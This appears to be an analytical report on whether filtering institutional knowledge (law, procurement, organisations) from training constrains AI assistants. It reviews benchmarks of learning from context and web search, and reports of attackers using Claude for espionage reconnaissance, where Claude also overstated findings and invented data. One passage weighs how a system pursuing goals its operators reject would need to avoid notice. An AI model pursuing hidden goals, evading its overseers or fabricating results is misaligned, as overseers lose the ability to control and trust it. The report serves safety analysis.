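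In the paper's own method, the model lists the context's requirements, drafts an answer with the list in view, then checks the draft against each item and fixes any errors. This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% to 28.1%, and two other models gained 5.3 and 6.2 points. When the model wrote the list only after drafting, the score was 23.7%, so the requirements apparently have to shape the answer from the start.

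Even with the list, GPT-5.1 failed most tasks. The list covered 83% of the requirements that GPT-5.1 still missed, so the model had usually found the rule but not followed it.

The method needs four calls to the model instead of one but adds no knowledge of law or commerce. A customer could add it to an assistant without the developer's help. Developers can also train models to learn better from documents. *Context-CoT* (2026) reports that training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on worked examples of reasoning from documents raised its CL-bench score from 9.1% to 12.9%, while training it on the answers alone made little difference. A developer who trains an assistant this way only to read engineering standards more carefully might also make it better at reading customs codes.

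### Tests with real law

Invented rules prevent a model from answering from memory, but real law also changes over time, so a reader has to know which version applies. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tests this with Korean law. The model receives a summary of a judgment and a description of a later change in the law. It then picks from four options the offence and trial dates for which a court would reach a similar conclusion.

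Guessing scores 25%. GPT-5 scored 33% at its minimal reasoning effort and 59% at the next setting, while Gemini 3 Flash rose from 46% to 77%. At the minimal setting, GPT-5 correctly answered only 5% of the questions that depended on the old law, compared with 60% of those that depended on the new. It seems to have applied the newer rule whether or not it was in force at the time. Jung and colleagues conclude that even recent models do badly on this kind of reasoning. But scores rose so much with one step up in effort that the models would probably do better still at higher settings.

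In another of their tasks, the model must decide whether the provisions in the context are enough to answer a legal question and, if not, which other provision is necessary. GPT-5 at low effort was right 97% of the time when the provisions were sufficient but only 65% of the time when some were missing. The heat-exchanger assistant could easily make this kind of mistake if a user attaches a procurement guide without the statute it depends on. If the assistant doesn't notice that the statute is missing, it will answer from the guide alone.

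Learning American law also means tracking precedent, because a later decision can overrule an earlier one. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested whether five models could identify the overruled case from the full text of the US Supreme Court decision that explicitly overruled it. The median decision was about 17,600 words long. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%, while the other three did far worse. Some answers named only one of several overruled cases. Others named a case that the decision only mentioned, or one that did not appear in it.

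GPT-5's accuracy was 82% for decisions since 1954 but only 35% for those before 1882, even though it had the full text each time. The oldest group has just 17 examples, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell much less, from 75% to 65%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models learned mostly from modern legal writing and so handle older terms and styles of argument less well. If they are right, a model's training affects how well it reads a document, even when the document contains the answer.

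### Do low scores mean that exclusion works?

Even with the rule book in its context, the best model in the original CL-bench study gave a fully correct answer less than a quarter of the time. Someone who favours excluding institutional knowledge from training might find these results encouraging, reasoning that a document only partly makes up for what training left out, and does so less well the longer it is.

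CL-bench doesn't test the effect of filtering legal and commercial concepts out of training. All ten models had ordinary training and presumably knew what a court, a contract and a tax were before they read about the fictional country. An assistant that had never learned these concepts would probably score lower, but the benchmark can't show how much lower. Filtering makes little difference to what a model knows about the particular rules of a new system, since even with ordinary training GPT-5.1 solved almost none of the tasks without the contexts.

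The scoring also makes the models look less capable than they are for many purposes. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5.1 passed 76% of the individual checks but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. *ContextGuard* (2026), which also studies CL-bench, observes that a model can get the main reasoning right and still fail because of a few scattered requirements. In one of the electron tasks, GPT-5.2 calculated the right angle but failed because it hadn't justified an assumption about the magnetic field or stated the units of the position data. An importer would care far more about getting the duty right than about a missing explanation.

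Zhong and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that most of the failures were near-misses. GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks by exactly one check, about a fifth of all the tasks it failed. Forgiving one missed check per task would raise its score from 23% to about 37%. Failed answers met about 64% of their requirements on average, so many had several things wrong. GPT-5.1 passed 73.4% of the content checks and 76.7% of the specification checks, so its errors were not mostly a matter of form. Specification checks account for so many of the failures partly because the benchmark contains so many of them.

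The usefulness of a partly correct answer depends on how the institution handles mistakes. Many offices return an incomplete form with a note of what is missing, so an assistant that gets three-quarters of the requirements right could finish in two or three rounds. A tender with a fixed deadline may allow only one attempt, and one missing signature can disqualify the bid. A system pursuing something its operators would reject has a further reason to avoid errors, since every returned form gives a person a chance to ask what the form is for. The weaknesses that CL-bench found would therefore hinder a long plan that has to go unnoticed much more than they would hinder routine paperwork.

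Dou and colleagues also did not measure how well people do on CL-bench, because the experts who wrote the material already know it and other people may lack the background to follow it. Newcomers do manage to import goods, but one with only an hour to read the customs code might also leave box 6 empty.

Any protection that comes from poor reading is likely to shrink, because developers want their models to read well. Dou and colleagues built CL-bench to encourage progress on this skill. In describing a later model, *Hy3 preview*, Tencent says it drew the benchmark from its own business scenarios, and it already claims solid gains in learning from context.

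## What a model must already know before a document helps

The models that struggled with CL-bench's fictional legal system had already learned what courts and contracts are. An assistant trained only on engineering might have to learn those concepts from the same pages that use them. Whether it could depends on how much existing knowledge affects what a learner can absorb. Management scholars asked this question about companies long before researchers applied it to language models.

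In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal tried to explain why some firms gain more than others from outside discoveries. They defined a firm's *absorptive capacity* as its ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and use it commercially, and argued that this ability depends largely on the related knowledge the firm already has. A firm's own research therefore produces inventions and also keeps its staff able to understand other people's. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to notice valuable developments in it.

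Their argument rests partly on psychological research, which found that people learn new things by linking them to things they already know. This seems likely to apply to language models too. An assistant that knows about adhesives but not finance could mistake the "bond" in a tender notice for a glued joint, and then have no reason to open a page about bank guarantees.

The parts of the theory about how departments share knowledge and whether research is worth paying for have no close equivalent in a single model. Cohen and Levinthal also expected firms to need years to build up background knowledge. A user can give a model a page of background in seconds, but will have to supply it again for the next job if the model has no persistent memory.

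### Teaching Python to a model from 1930

*Vintage* language models, trained only on old text, come closest to showing what happens when a model lacks a concept. One of them, talkie, was trained on text meant to predate 1931, though its filter let through some information about the New Deal. Its 260 billion tokens of training text include newspapers, patents and court decisions, so it should know a fair amount about institutions, but it lacks the concept of a digital computer.

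Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on text from the web. They compared several such pairs on HumanEval, a test that asks for short Python programs. Each model saw a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples and had 100 attempts at each problem. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct, which is generous, since a user would still have to work out which one.

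The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Their correct programs were all one-liners, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to an example. In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. Talkie copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. People wrote about ciphers long before 1931, so talkie may already have learned how such ciphers work and needed only the notation.

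The gap between the twins has causes besides the missing concept. Software had transcribed talkie's training text from scanned pages, often badly. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same computation. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. On general knowledge tests, removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 only halved talkie's deficit. The modern twin had also seen real code in training, which gave it practice as well as the concept.

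Talkie does better than its twin on material from talkie's own period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions drawn from texts of 1831 to 1930 by checking which answer each model gave the highest probability. Talkie was correct on 44% of the knowledge and inference questions and its twin on 34%. Some of the benchmark's wrong answers merely sound too modern, which may have helped talkie, but the result makes it unlikely that talkie failed at Python only because it is a poor model.

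Further training narrowed the gap much more than examples in the prompt did. According to Featherless AI's *ricdomolm/talkie-1930-coder* (2026), a hosting company's page about a modified talkie, a developer fine-tuned talkie on records of software engineering work and tested it on repairing real programs. Talkie solved 4.5% of the tasks and its twin solved 5.8% after the same training, with overlapping margins of error. Both scores are low and the test differs from HumanEval, so this only hints that a model can learn from training what it can't learn from a few examples.

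Levine and colleagues hoped to release a successor comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but the talkie that Underwood and colleagues tested in *Chronologic* that September was still the 13-billion-parameter version. Other vintage models are smaller. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 7.2 billion parameters, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes Polish models of up to 349 million parameters, trained on text from 1800 to 1918. Both studies measured how unlikely later events or words were according to the model. This helps confirm that the model lacks the knowledge, but it doesn't show how well the model would learn from an explanation.

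*TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) suggests what a model may do with a concept it lacks. Its model, trained on text from 1800 to 1875, described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". A model with only 1.2 billion parameters would make strange mistakes anyway. But an assistant that mistook a bid bond for glue would also be explaining something unfamiliar through the nearest familiar thing.

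All these models are weak by current standards. Luo and colleagues found that talkie answered 56% of a set of easy science questions correctly, while a modern model with less than a third as many parameters answered 77%. A much larger model that lacked institutional concepts might learn them from a document far more easily than talkie learned Python.

### A grammar book and a new word

In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues tested whether larger models could learn to translate Kalamang using material from a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. Kalamang is a language of Indonesian New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The researchers scored translations from 0 to 100 by how closely their letter sequences matched a reference translation. The best model scored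 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had learned from the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the grammar book's translated example sentences from its explanations of grammar in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* Almost all the improvement in translation came from the examples rather than the explanations. Information about grammar was more useful for tasks about grammar, such as labelling the parts of words.

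*Read it in Two Steps* (2025), a study of Zhuang, a language of southern China, offers a partial explanation. Models had trouble finding the relevant grammar rule. When given the rule, they could apply it if it was simple but struggled if it was complicated. Writing the rules as code helped with both problems. An engineering assistant might likewise get more from a procurement procedure written as a flowchart than from the regulation itself.

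If the Kalamang result applies to bidding, a folder of past bids could teach the assistant more than the regulation does. It may not apply completely, because example sentences supply the vocabulary a translator needs, whereas a folder of successful bids may not show the rule that disqualified the others. The models also already knew what nouns and verbs are, so Kalamang was a new instance of something familiar. An assistant with no concept of a contract would have more to learn.

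A single example sentence can help a model define a new word. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) tested 21 models on recent Korean coinages, such as one that combines "rested" and "youth" to describe economically inactive young people. For words that appeared after a model's training data ended, the 13 commercial models gave a correct definition 11.1% of the time on average without an example, and 31.2% when given one sentence that used the word.

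The models were much better at choosing the word that belonged in a sentence. The commercial ones chose correctly from four options 83.3% of the time for words newer than their training, and accuracy was still about 86% on words that a model had been unable to define. A model may therefore enter the right term on a form without being able to say what it means. A test of institutional knowledge that asks for definitions would miss this ability.

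Stronger models also learned far more from the one sentence. After reading it, GPT-3.5 Turbo could define 5% of the newer words and GPT-5 could define 49%, though Kim and colleagues tested each model on different words because the models' training data ended at different times. Both models already had the concepts of work and youth, so the test mostly measured whether they could attach a new label to familiar ideas.

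### Knowing when a rule applies

Worked examples can also lead a model to apply a false rule to the real world. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a false rule about a subject such as physics or statistics, several worked examples that followed it, and a question about the real world. They didn't tell the models that the rule was false, but they included hints, such as describing it as somebody's personal theory. Among answers that followed either the real rule or the false one, the real rule accounted for 55% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers and between 14% and 45% for each of the other five leading models.

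The false rules misled the models mainly through the worked examples. When Li and colleagues removed the examples from the prompts of a family of smaller models, the share of realistic answers rose by about 30 percentage points, compared with 8 points when they removed only the statement of the rule. Across this family, which ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models were much better at ordinary in-context learning but slightly worse at resisting the false rules. Some kinds of training intended to improve in-context learning also made models worse at resisting them. Li and colleagues improved both abilities by training on a mixture of cases where the demonstrated rule applied and cases where it did not.

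Suppose a user gives the heat-exchanger assistant five successful bids to private factories, none of which needed a bank guarantee, and asks for a similar bid to a city. The assistant may leave the guarantee out. Someone who knew a little about public purchasing would ask whether cities follow the same rules. The models in the experiment had presumably learned the textbook science they needed and still often ignored it. An assistant without institutional knowledge would have no such background to check the examples against, unless the user also supplied the regulation.

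### Reading a procurement regulation

Suppose the assistant does receive the city's procurement regulation, which contains this invented clause:

*A tenderer for a supply contract above the threshold shall lodge a bid bond from a licensed surety. The authority shall reject a tender without one.*

The assistant can interpret some of this with the regulation alone, but other parts depend on documents that the user may not have attached.

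| Term | Where the assistant could find the meaning |
|---|---|
| Tenderer, supply contract | The regulation's own list of definitions |
| Threshold | A notice that the finance ministry issues each year |
| Licensed surety | The insurance law, and a public register of licensed firms |
| Bid bond | The regulation gives the amount, 2% of the price, but a guide for bidders explains what it is for |
| Shall | Probably already known, because engineering standards use it for requirements |

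The threshold is the easiest gap to fill. Once the assistant has the notice, it can compare two numbers without knowing why the ministry chose that amount. The register is nearly as easy to use if the assistant knows it needs a name from the list.

The bid bond is harder. A legal dictionary might define it as a surety's guarantee that the bidder will enter into the contract if the buyer awards it. The assistant must then look up "surety", which the dictionary defines as a party that accepts liability for another party's obligation. The entry for "liability" says "legal obligation", and the entry for "obligation" refers back to "liability". Each definition is correct, but an assistant that knows none of these words could keep looking them up indefinitely without learning what they mean.

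A glossary written for newcomers avoids circular definitions by using ordinary words. It might define a bid bond as a document in which an insurer agrees to pay the city 2% of the price if the city picks your offer and you then refuse the job. To use this definition, the assistant needs only the concepts of an offer, a payment and a refusal. If the filter has removed even those, the writer could compare the bond to a penalty in a design calculation, since engineers routinely write penalties into the function a program minimises. The comparison would convey the incentive but not that a third organisation, the insurer, makes the payment.

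The Kalamang results suggest adding a completed bond to the glossary. The sample would show the assistant where the names, the amount and the signatures go. The assistant would still need the regulation to know when a bond is necessary. A simple glossary might also omit an important condition, such as how long the bond must stay valid after the closing date.

### Looking up the words in the definition

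With a search tool, the assistant could try to build the glossary itself by looking up each unfamiliar term and then the unfamiliar terms in its definition. If every definition contained three new terms, three rounds would take 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 look-ups. Real definitions share many terms, so the number would usually be smaller. Errors would still accumulate. If the assistant needed ten terms and had a 90% chance of understanding each one correctly, it would get all ten right only about 35% of the time, assuming the errors were independent.

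The process works only if it eventually reaches words the assistant already understands. This seems likely on the open web, which has pages that explain public purchasing to schoolchildren, new business owners and recent immigrants. The assistant could also ask another language model with ordinary training to explain the clause in engineering terms. Cohen and Levinthal described "gatekeepers" in firms, employees who translate outside information for their colleagues, but noted that the colleagues still need some background to use it.

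Deciding when to search is a harder problem. An assistant that has never seen the word "surety" has a clear reason to look it up, but one that has learned the wrong meaning of "bond" for the context has no such reason. Search would therefore probably be better at filling obvious gaps than at correcting misunderstandings. Nobody can say how serious this problem is until someone trains a capable model on engineering alone and gives it a search tool.

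### Concepts and facts

Leaving a fact out of training provides little protection unless the operator can also keep the model from reading the document that states it. Even an assistant with ordinary training would need the finance ministry's notice, because the threshold changes every year.

Excluding a concept could hinder the assistant much more. Without the idea that one organisation can bind itself to pay another, it might misread bid bonds, warranties, leases and insurance policies, and not notice the mistake. It would probably need an explanation and several examples to use the idea reliably. Talkie's very limited success with Python suggests that a few examples alone may not be enough, at least for a small model.

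This protection is also easier to lose all at once. The threshold helps with one city's contracts for one year, but an assistant that has learned what a guarantee is can apply the idea to every city and every bank. If the software saves a good explanation in persistent memory, the assistant has it for every later job. The large differences between older and newer models in *KoAGE* suggest that a single explanation will also help more as models improve.

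To get this protection, a developer would need to remove the general concepts from the training data. These are the hardest part of institutional knowledge to filter out, and an assistant needs some of them for engineering anyway. An assistant that understands requirements, deadlines and penalties already has much of what it needs to follow the bid-bond clause once somebody explains the insurer's role.

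## Finding out about organisations and infrastructure by searching open sources

With a search tool, the heat-exchanger assistant chooses what to learn about, rather than depending on a user to attach a procurement guide, and it can revise that choice after every page. A language model that works this way is a *search agent*, and AI companies sell the more thorough ones as "deep research" tools.

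### How a search agent works

*HybridResearcher* (2026), a study of research agents, describes an agent with three tools. A search tool takes a query and returns five documents from a fixed collection, each with an identifier and a short extract. A reading tool fetches the full text of any of them, and an answering tool submits the answer and ends the run. The software stops the agent after 300 turns or an hour.

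The model decides what to do between these steps. A user might ask the assistant how soon a condenser that draws water from a particular river could start running. The assistant first considers whether anyone has to approve the intake. It searches for the river's name together with "cooling water" and finds a page from the regional water authority, which requires a permit for large intakes. It notes the size limit. The page gives no waiting time, so the assistant searches for past permit decisions. It finds three that took between seven and nine months, then stops searching and answers.

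The user mentioned neither the permit nor the authority. The assistant found the authority's name on one page and used it to find other pages. Nobody can list in advance what such an assistant will learn during a job unless the operator limits where the tool can search.

### Scores on BrowseComp

OpenAI released BrowseComp, a widely used test of this ability, in April 2025. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes its 1,266 questions, which cover subjects including entertainment, science, history, politics and geography. Their writers chose answers that are hard to find but short and easy to check. A question might require the agent to find the one person who has five listed characteristics. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT, with or without browsing, and an early version of its Deep Research agent could not solve the questions.

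Scores have risen quickly since then. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a table of results from 2025, lists Deep Research at 51.5% and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent at 68.9%. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard shows that by June 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 85.9% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 84.3%, or 88.5% with several agents working together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, gives 91.5% for Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev lists Sol at 92.2%, higher than OpenAI's figure for Astra, so the order of the leading models is not reliable.

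Most of these scores come from the companies that make the models. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, ran its own comparison in August 2026. Its best result was 89.0% (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 91.3%), from Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 rounds of searching. This is close to the developers' figures. However, the questions have circulated for more than a year, and the training data of some newer models may have included answers.

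### Finding a document and reading it

A BrowseComp score depends on the search engine as well as the model, and the live web keeps changing. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by giving every agent the same fixed collection of documents.

The researchers first gave OpenAI's o3 model the questions and their answers and asked it to find web pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages and searching for missing evidence, after which 830 questions remained. To make the search realistic, the researchers added pages that looked relevant but weren't. They found these by breaking each question into about seven simpler ones and searching for those. The collection has 100,195 documents, with about six containing evidence and 76 misleading ones for each question.

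The team tested the agents with two search tools. The keyword tool ranks documents by the words they share with the query, while the semantic tool ranks them by how close they are to it in meaning. The team also gave two of the models all the evidence, so they didn't need to search.

| Model | Keyword search | Semantic search | All evidence supplied | Semantic searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
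| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | not tested | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | not tested | 24.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% | 0.9 |

GPT-4.1 answered nearly every question when given the evidence, but when it had to search, it found enough evidence for only about a third of them. Part of the gap arose because the agents saw only the first 512 tokens of each search result. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its score rose to 43.6%, still less than half its score with the evidence supplied. Qwen3-32B answered almost as well as GPT-4.1 when given the evidence, but it searched less than once per question on average.

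The results also show how much an agent gains by revising its queries. When Chen and colleagues entered each question verbatim into the semantic tool, the top 100 results contained 48% of the evidence documents. GPT-5 found 79% from roughly the same number of results, making about 22 searches that returned five each. These models are from 2025, and the later BrowseComp scores suggest that their successors search much better.

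A real search covers far more than 100,000 documents. When the team added nearly 9.7 million other web pages, Qwen3-32B's score with the semantic tool fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, but they didn't repeat the test with a strong agent. *CORE* (2026) uses two later versions with larger collections, one with 232 questions and about 6.1 million Wikipedia articles, and another based on a web collection of 400 billion tokens. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) found large and consistent gaps between versions of the BrowseComp-Plus collection in different languages, though it ran each setup only once. An agent may therefore find it harder to learn about a town whose permit office publishes only in a less common language.

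Finding out how an organisation works differs from most of these tests. To describe how a water authority makes decisions, an agent would have to combine information from its budgets, minutes and past permits, some of which may conflict. WideSearch, which *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes as a test of large-scale information gathering, is closer to this task than BrowseComp. A high BrowseComp score is good evidence that an agent can find an obscure published fact about an authority, but weaker evidence that it can explain how the authority works.

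### Research on real organisations

Companies that sell AI models publish reports on how criminals and spies misuse them. These reports describe agents researching real organisations, but concentrate on notable cases and rarely measure accuracy.

The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state-backed hackers using language models to gather public information about possible targets, identify decision-makers and map organisational hierarchies. The May edition adds that attackers had asked about the structure of particular departments and large companies' relationships with outside firms. According to Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), AI shortens the time between choosing a target and first contacting it.

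Such requests are plainly for institutional knowledge, but we can't tell from them whether the answers were right. Google's researchers wrote in February that they had not yet seen these groups gain "breakthrough capabilities". The main benefit so far seems to be speed, since a patient person could have compiled many of the same profiles by hand.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) describes an earlier experiment that did measure accuracy. The researchers' tool collected public information about participants and found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases. Emails based on these profiles persuaded 54% of recipients to click a link, the same share as emails by human experts. However, the profiles were of individuals, and many people describe their own work online more openly than organisations describe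 their internal workings.

The most detailed account of an agent doing this work is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main stages, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work and carried out the reconnaissance nearly autonomously. Much of that reconnaissance involved examining computer systems directly, so the case is better evidence of how an agent can map infrastructure than of how it can learn an organisation's rules from public documents.

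Claude's mistakes also slowed the group down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check all its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Presenting public information as a discovery may have been exaggeration, or it may have been a failure to judge what an organisation normally keeps secret. Judging that takes some institutional knowledge, so a model without that knowledge would probably misjudge secrecy more often.

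Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated had since adopted this way of working. One espionage group used AI to collect public information for its lists of targets. People still set the targets, however, and Microsoft found in March 2026 that human operators also controlled the objectives, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage of the attack*. In these cases, people who already understood organisations decided what was worth finding out, and the model did much of the searching.

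### Wrong answers and invented facts

The best agents still get roughly one BrowseComp question in ten wrong. A wrong answer does less damage if the agent reports low confidence in it, so Chen and colleagues had each agent report its confidence in its answers. GPT-5's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 9 percentage points. GPT-4.1's differed by about 55 points, and since it answered only 35% of the questions correctly, it must usually have been far too confident.

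Citations make an answer easier to check, but they can also be wrong. Of the documents GPT-5 cited, the students had marked 83% as evidence, compared with 59% for GPT-4.1 and 20% for Qwen3-32B. Some of the other citations may have been useful pages that nobody had marked. More seriously, while the team was building the test, o3 listed some web addresses that did not exist, even though it had been given the correct answers. The team dropped 137 of 1,142 questions because it couldn't retrieve at least one of the pages, though in some cases the pages were real and the trouble was technical.

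Newer models may invent less information. OpenAI reports that on its own internal hallucination benchmark, where lower is better, Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%. This result may not apply to long searches.

Every BrowseComp question has a published answer, so the benchmark also doesn't test what an agent does when no answer has been published, which is common in research on organisations. An agent looking for the name of the engineer who reviews cooling-water permits may find no page that gives it, and should then report that. An agent that guesses whenever it finds nothing could do well on BrowseComp and still invent the engineer's name.

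### What organisations don't publish

The water authority's website probably gives the application form, the fee and the legal time limit for a decision, but it is much less likely to include the internal checklist for reviewers. Its staff page may still list an engineer who retired in the spring. Perhaps nobody has written down that reviewers send back any application without a fish survey, even though the rules make the survey optional, or that phoning before applying saves a month.

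An agent can sometimes work out part of this from open sources. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February report describes a North Korean group that used public information to map technical jobs and salaries at defence and security companies. Published permit decisions might reveal the unwritten rule about fish surveys if enough of them mention a survey. Other facts can't be found this way. One espionage group in Anthropic's 2026 report learned about a manufacturer's suppliers and an unannounced product by analysing stolen software. The group was already using AI to search public sources, so it presumably could not get everything it wanted from them.

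The gaps in open sources would hinder a plan that depends on how particular people behave, but they matter much less for one that follows the normal procedure, because public bodies publish their procedures for outsiders to use.

### Knowing which questions to ask

Like the models tested on CL-bench, all these agents had ordinary training, so their results show little about an assistant without institutional knowledge. Such an assistant might never look for the relevant pages, or might misunderstand the ones it found.

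In the river example, everything followed from the assistant first asking whether anyone had to approve the intake. An assistant trained only on engineering might ask about the river's temperature and flow and never think of approval. An unfamiliar word in a document gives it a reason to search, but nothing prompts it to search for an authority that nobody has mentioned.

The assistant could still find out about permits by accident, since a page about cooling-water intakes may well mention them. It could also ask a very general question, such as what a company must do before installing a condenser, and find a checklist for newcomers. Checklists like this tell the assistant what to ask about common tasks, but nobody has written one for an unusual plan, so the assistant would have to work out for itself which institutions could help or stand in the way. Many of the plans that operators would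 most want to prevent are probably unusual in this sense, so a lack of institutional knowledge might hinder them more than it hinders routine work.

BrowseComp-Plus can't be used to measure the size of this effect. It separates searching from reading, but the models tested on it differ in size, design and training, so it doesn't isolate what prior knowledge contributes. Its questions also state what the agent should look for.

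A better experiment would use a matched pair like O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models, but with institutional text filtered out instead of biology. Researchers would train both models to search equally well on scientific questions, then give them comparable open-ended tasks, such as planning how to get a condenser approved, under three conditions: searching freely, searching with an expert's list of questions, and reading evidence supplied to them. If the filtered model fell behind only when it searched freely, its main problem would be identifying what to search for. If it fell behind even when given the evidence, the problem would be understanding it.

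The biology models are less than a quarter the size of Qwen3-32B, which hardly searched at all, so a useful comparison would probably require much larger models.

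## What it costs to fetch knowledge instead of having learned it

A model that has learned how public tenders work can use that knowledge in any answer without looking it up. An assistant trained without it has to read about tenders in a document or on the web, usually again for each new job. If fetching is expensive, slow or unreliable, excluding institutional knowledge from training still has some value even when the assistant can look that knowledge up. Fetching may also be easier to supervise, because people can read a document but not a model's weights.

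### The price of re-reading a rule book

AI companies charge for every token a model reads or writes. Suppose the heat-exchanger assistant needs a 10,000-token procurement guide for each of 1,000 jobs and handles each job in one call to the model. The guide would add 10 million input tokens in total. Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens in November 2026, so reading the guide would cost $40, or four cents a job.

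*Prompt caching* makes this much cheaper. The company stores the result of processing a text and charges less when later requests reuse it. On Opus 5.5, storing text costs $5 per million tokens and reusing it costs $0.20 per million. The guide would cost five cents on the first job and a fifth of a cent on each later one, for a total of about $2.05.

| Model | 1,000 readings without caching | With caching |
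|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 (2024) | $150.00 | $15.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | $40.00 | $2.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (2024) | $30.00 | $3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | $20.00 | $1.02 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (2024) | $2.50 | $0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) | $1.00 | $0.10 |

The figures for the 2024 models use a price list that Anthropic published in 2025. The price of reading cached text has fallen faster than the price of reading uncached text, partly because the discount for caching has grown. In October 2025 Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal price for cached text, and it now charges a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

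The cached totals apply only if the jobs follow one another closely, because the standard cache lasts five minutes. A one-hour cache costs $8 per million tokens to write on Opus 5.5. With 20 jobs an hour for 50 hours, and the guide written to the cache once an hour, the total would be about $5.90. If the jobs came a day apart, caching wouldn't help and the total would return to $40.

Reasoning about the guide can cost more than reading it. Opus 5.5's output costs $20 per million tokens, so 500 tokens of reasoning on each job would add $10 per 1,000 jobs.

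Searching costs more than re-reading one guide, but not much more. Anthropic charges one cent per web search, and reading an average web page of about 2,500 tokens with Opus 5.5 costs another cent. The pages stay in the context, so the model reads them again at every later step. An assistant that makes 20 searches, opens one page after each and keeps them all would read 525,000 tokens of web pages in total, counting repeats. This would cost $2.10 without caching, plus 20 cents for the searches.

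The choice of model can matter more than the amount of text. Letta's *Context-Bench*, a leaderboard last updated in February 2026, tests how well agents find facts in files and reason about them. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 83% and cost $38.75, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59% and cost $619.54.

Cost is therefore not a real barrier to supplying a rule book or running a few dozen searches for an important job. It could become one if an operator loaded a whole legal library into every call. If the library were 900,000 tokens, which Opus 5.5 can accept in one request, 1,000 calls would cost $3,600, or about $184 with ideal caching. The operator could avoid most of that cost by searching the library and loading only the relevant parts.

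### Delay

Caching also shortens the wait, because the model doesn't have to reprocess the guide each time. Searching takes longer. GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question on BrowseComp-Plus, which would take nearly four minutes at ten seconds per search.

Delay would hinder a system that has to react to people within seconds, but most dealings with institutions are slower than that. A four-minute delay could lose a telephone negotiation, for example, but makes no difference when an authority takes seven months to decide on a cooling-water permit. Waiting is also cheap, since Anthropic charges eight cents an hour to run a hosted agent, plus the price of its tokens. Operators in a hurry can pay double for a mode in which Opus 5.5 writes up to 2.5 times as fast.

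### Finding the right passage

Reliability is a more serious problem. In a common test, a model must answer a question about one sentence, the "needle", hidden in a long text. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) describes the plain version of this test as largely saturated, meaning that recent models nearly always pass. However, the paper adds that models still rely heavily on matching words and do much worse when the relevant information is plentiful and scattered.

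Modarressi and colleagues built the benchmark NoLiMa in 2025 to remove the matching words between a question and the text that answers it. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden.

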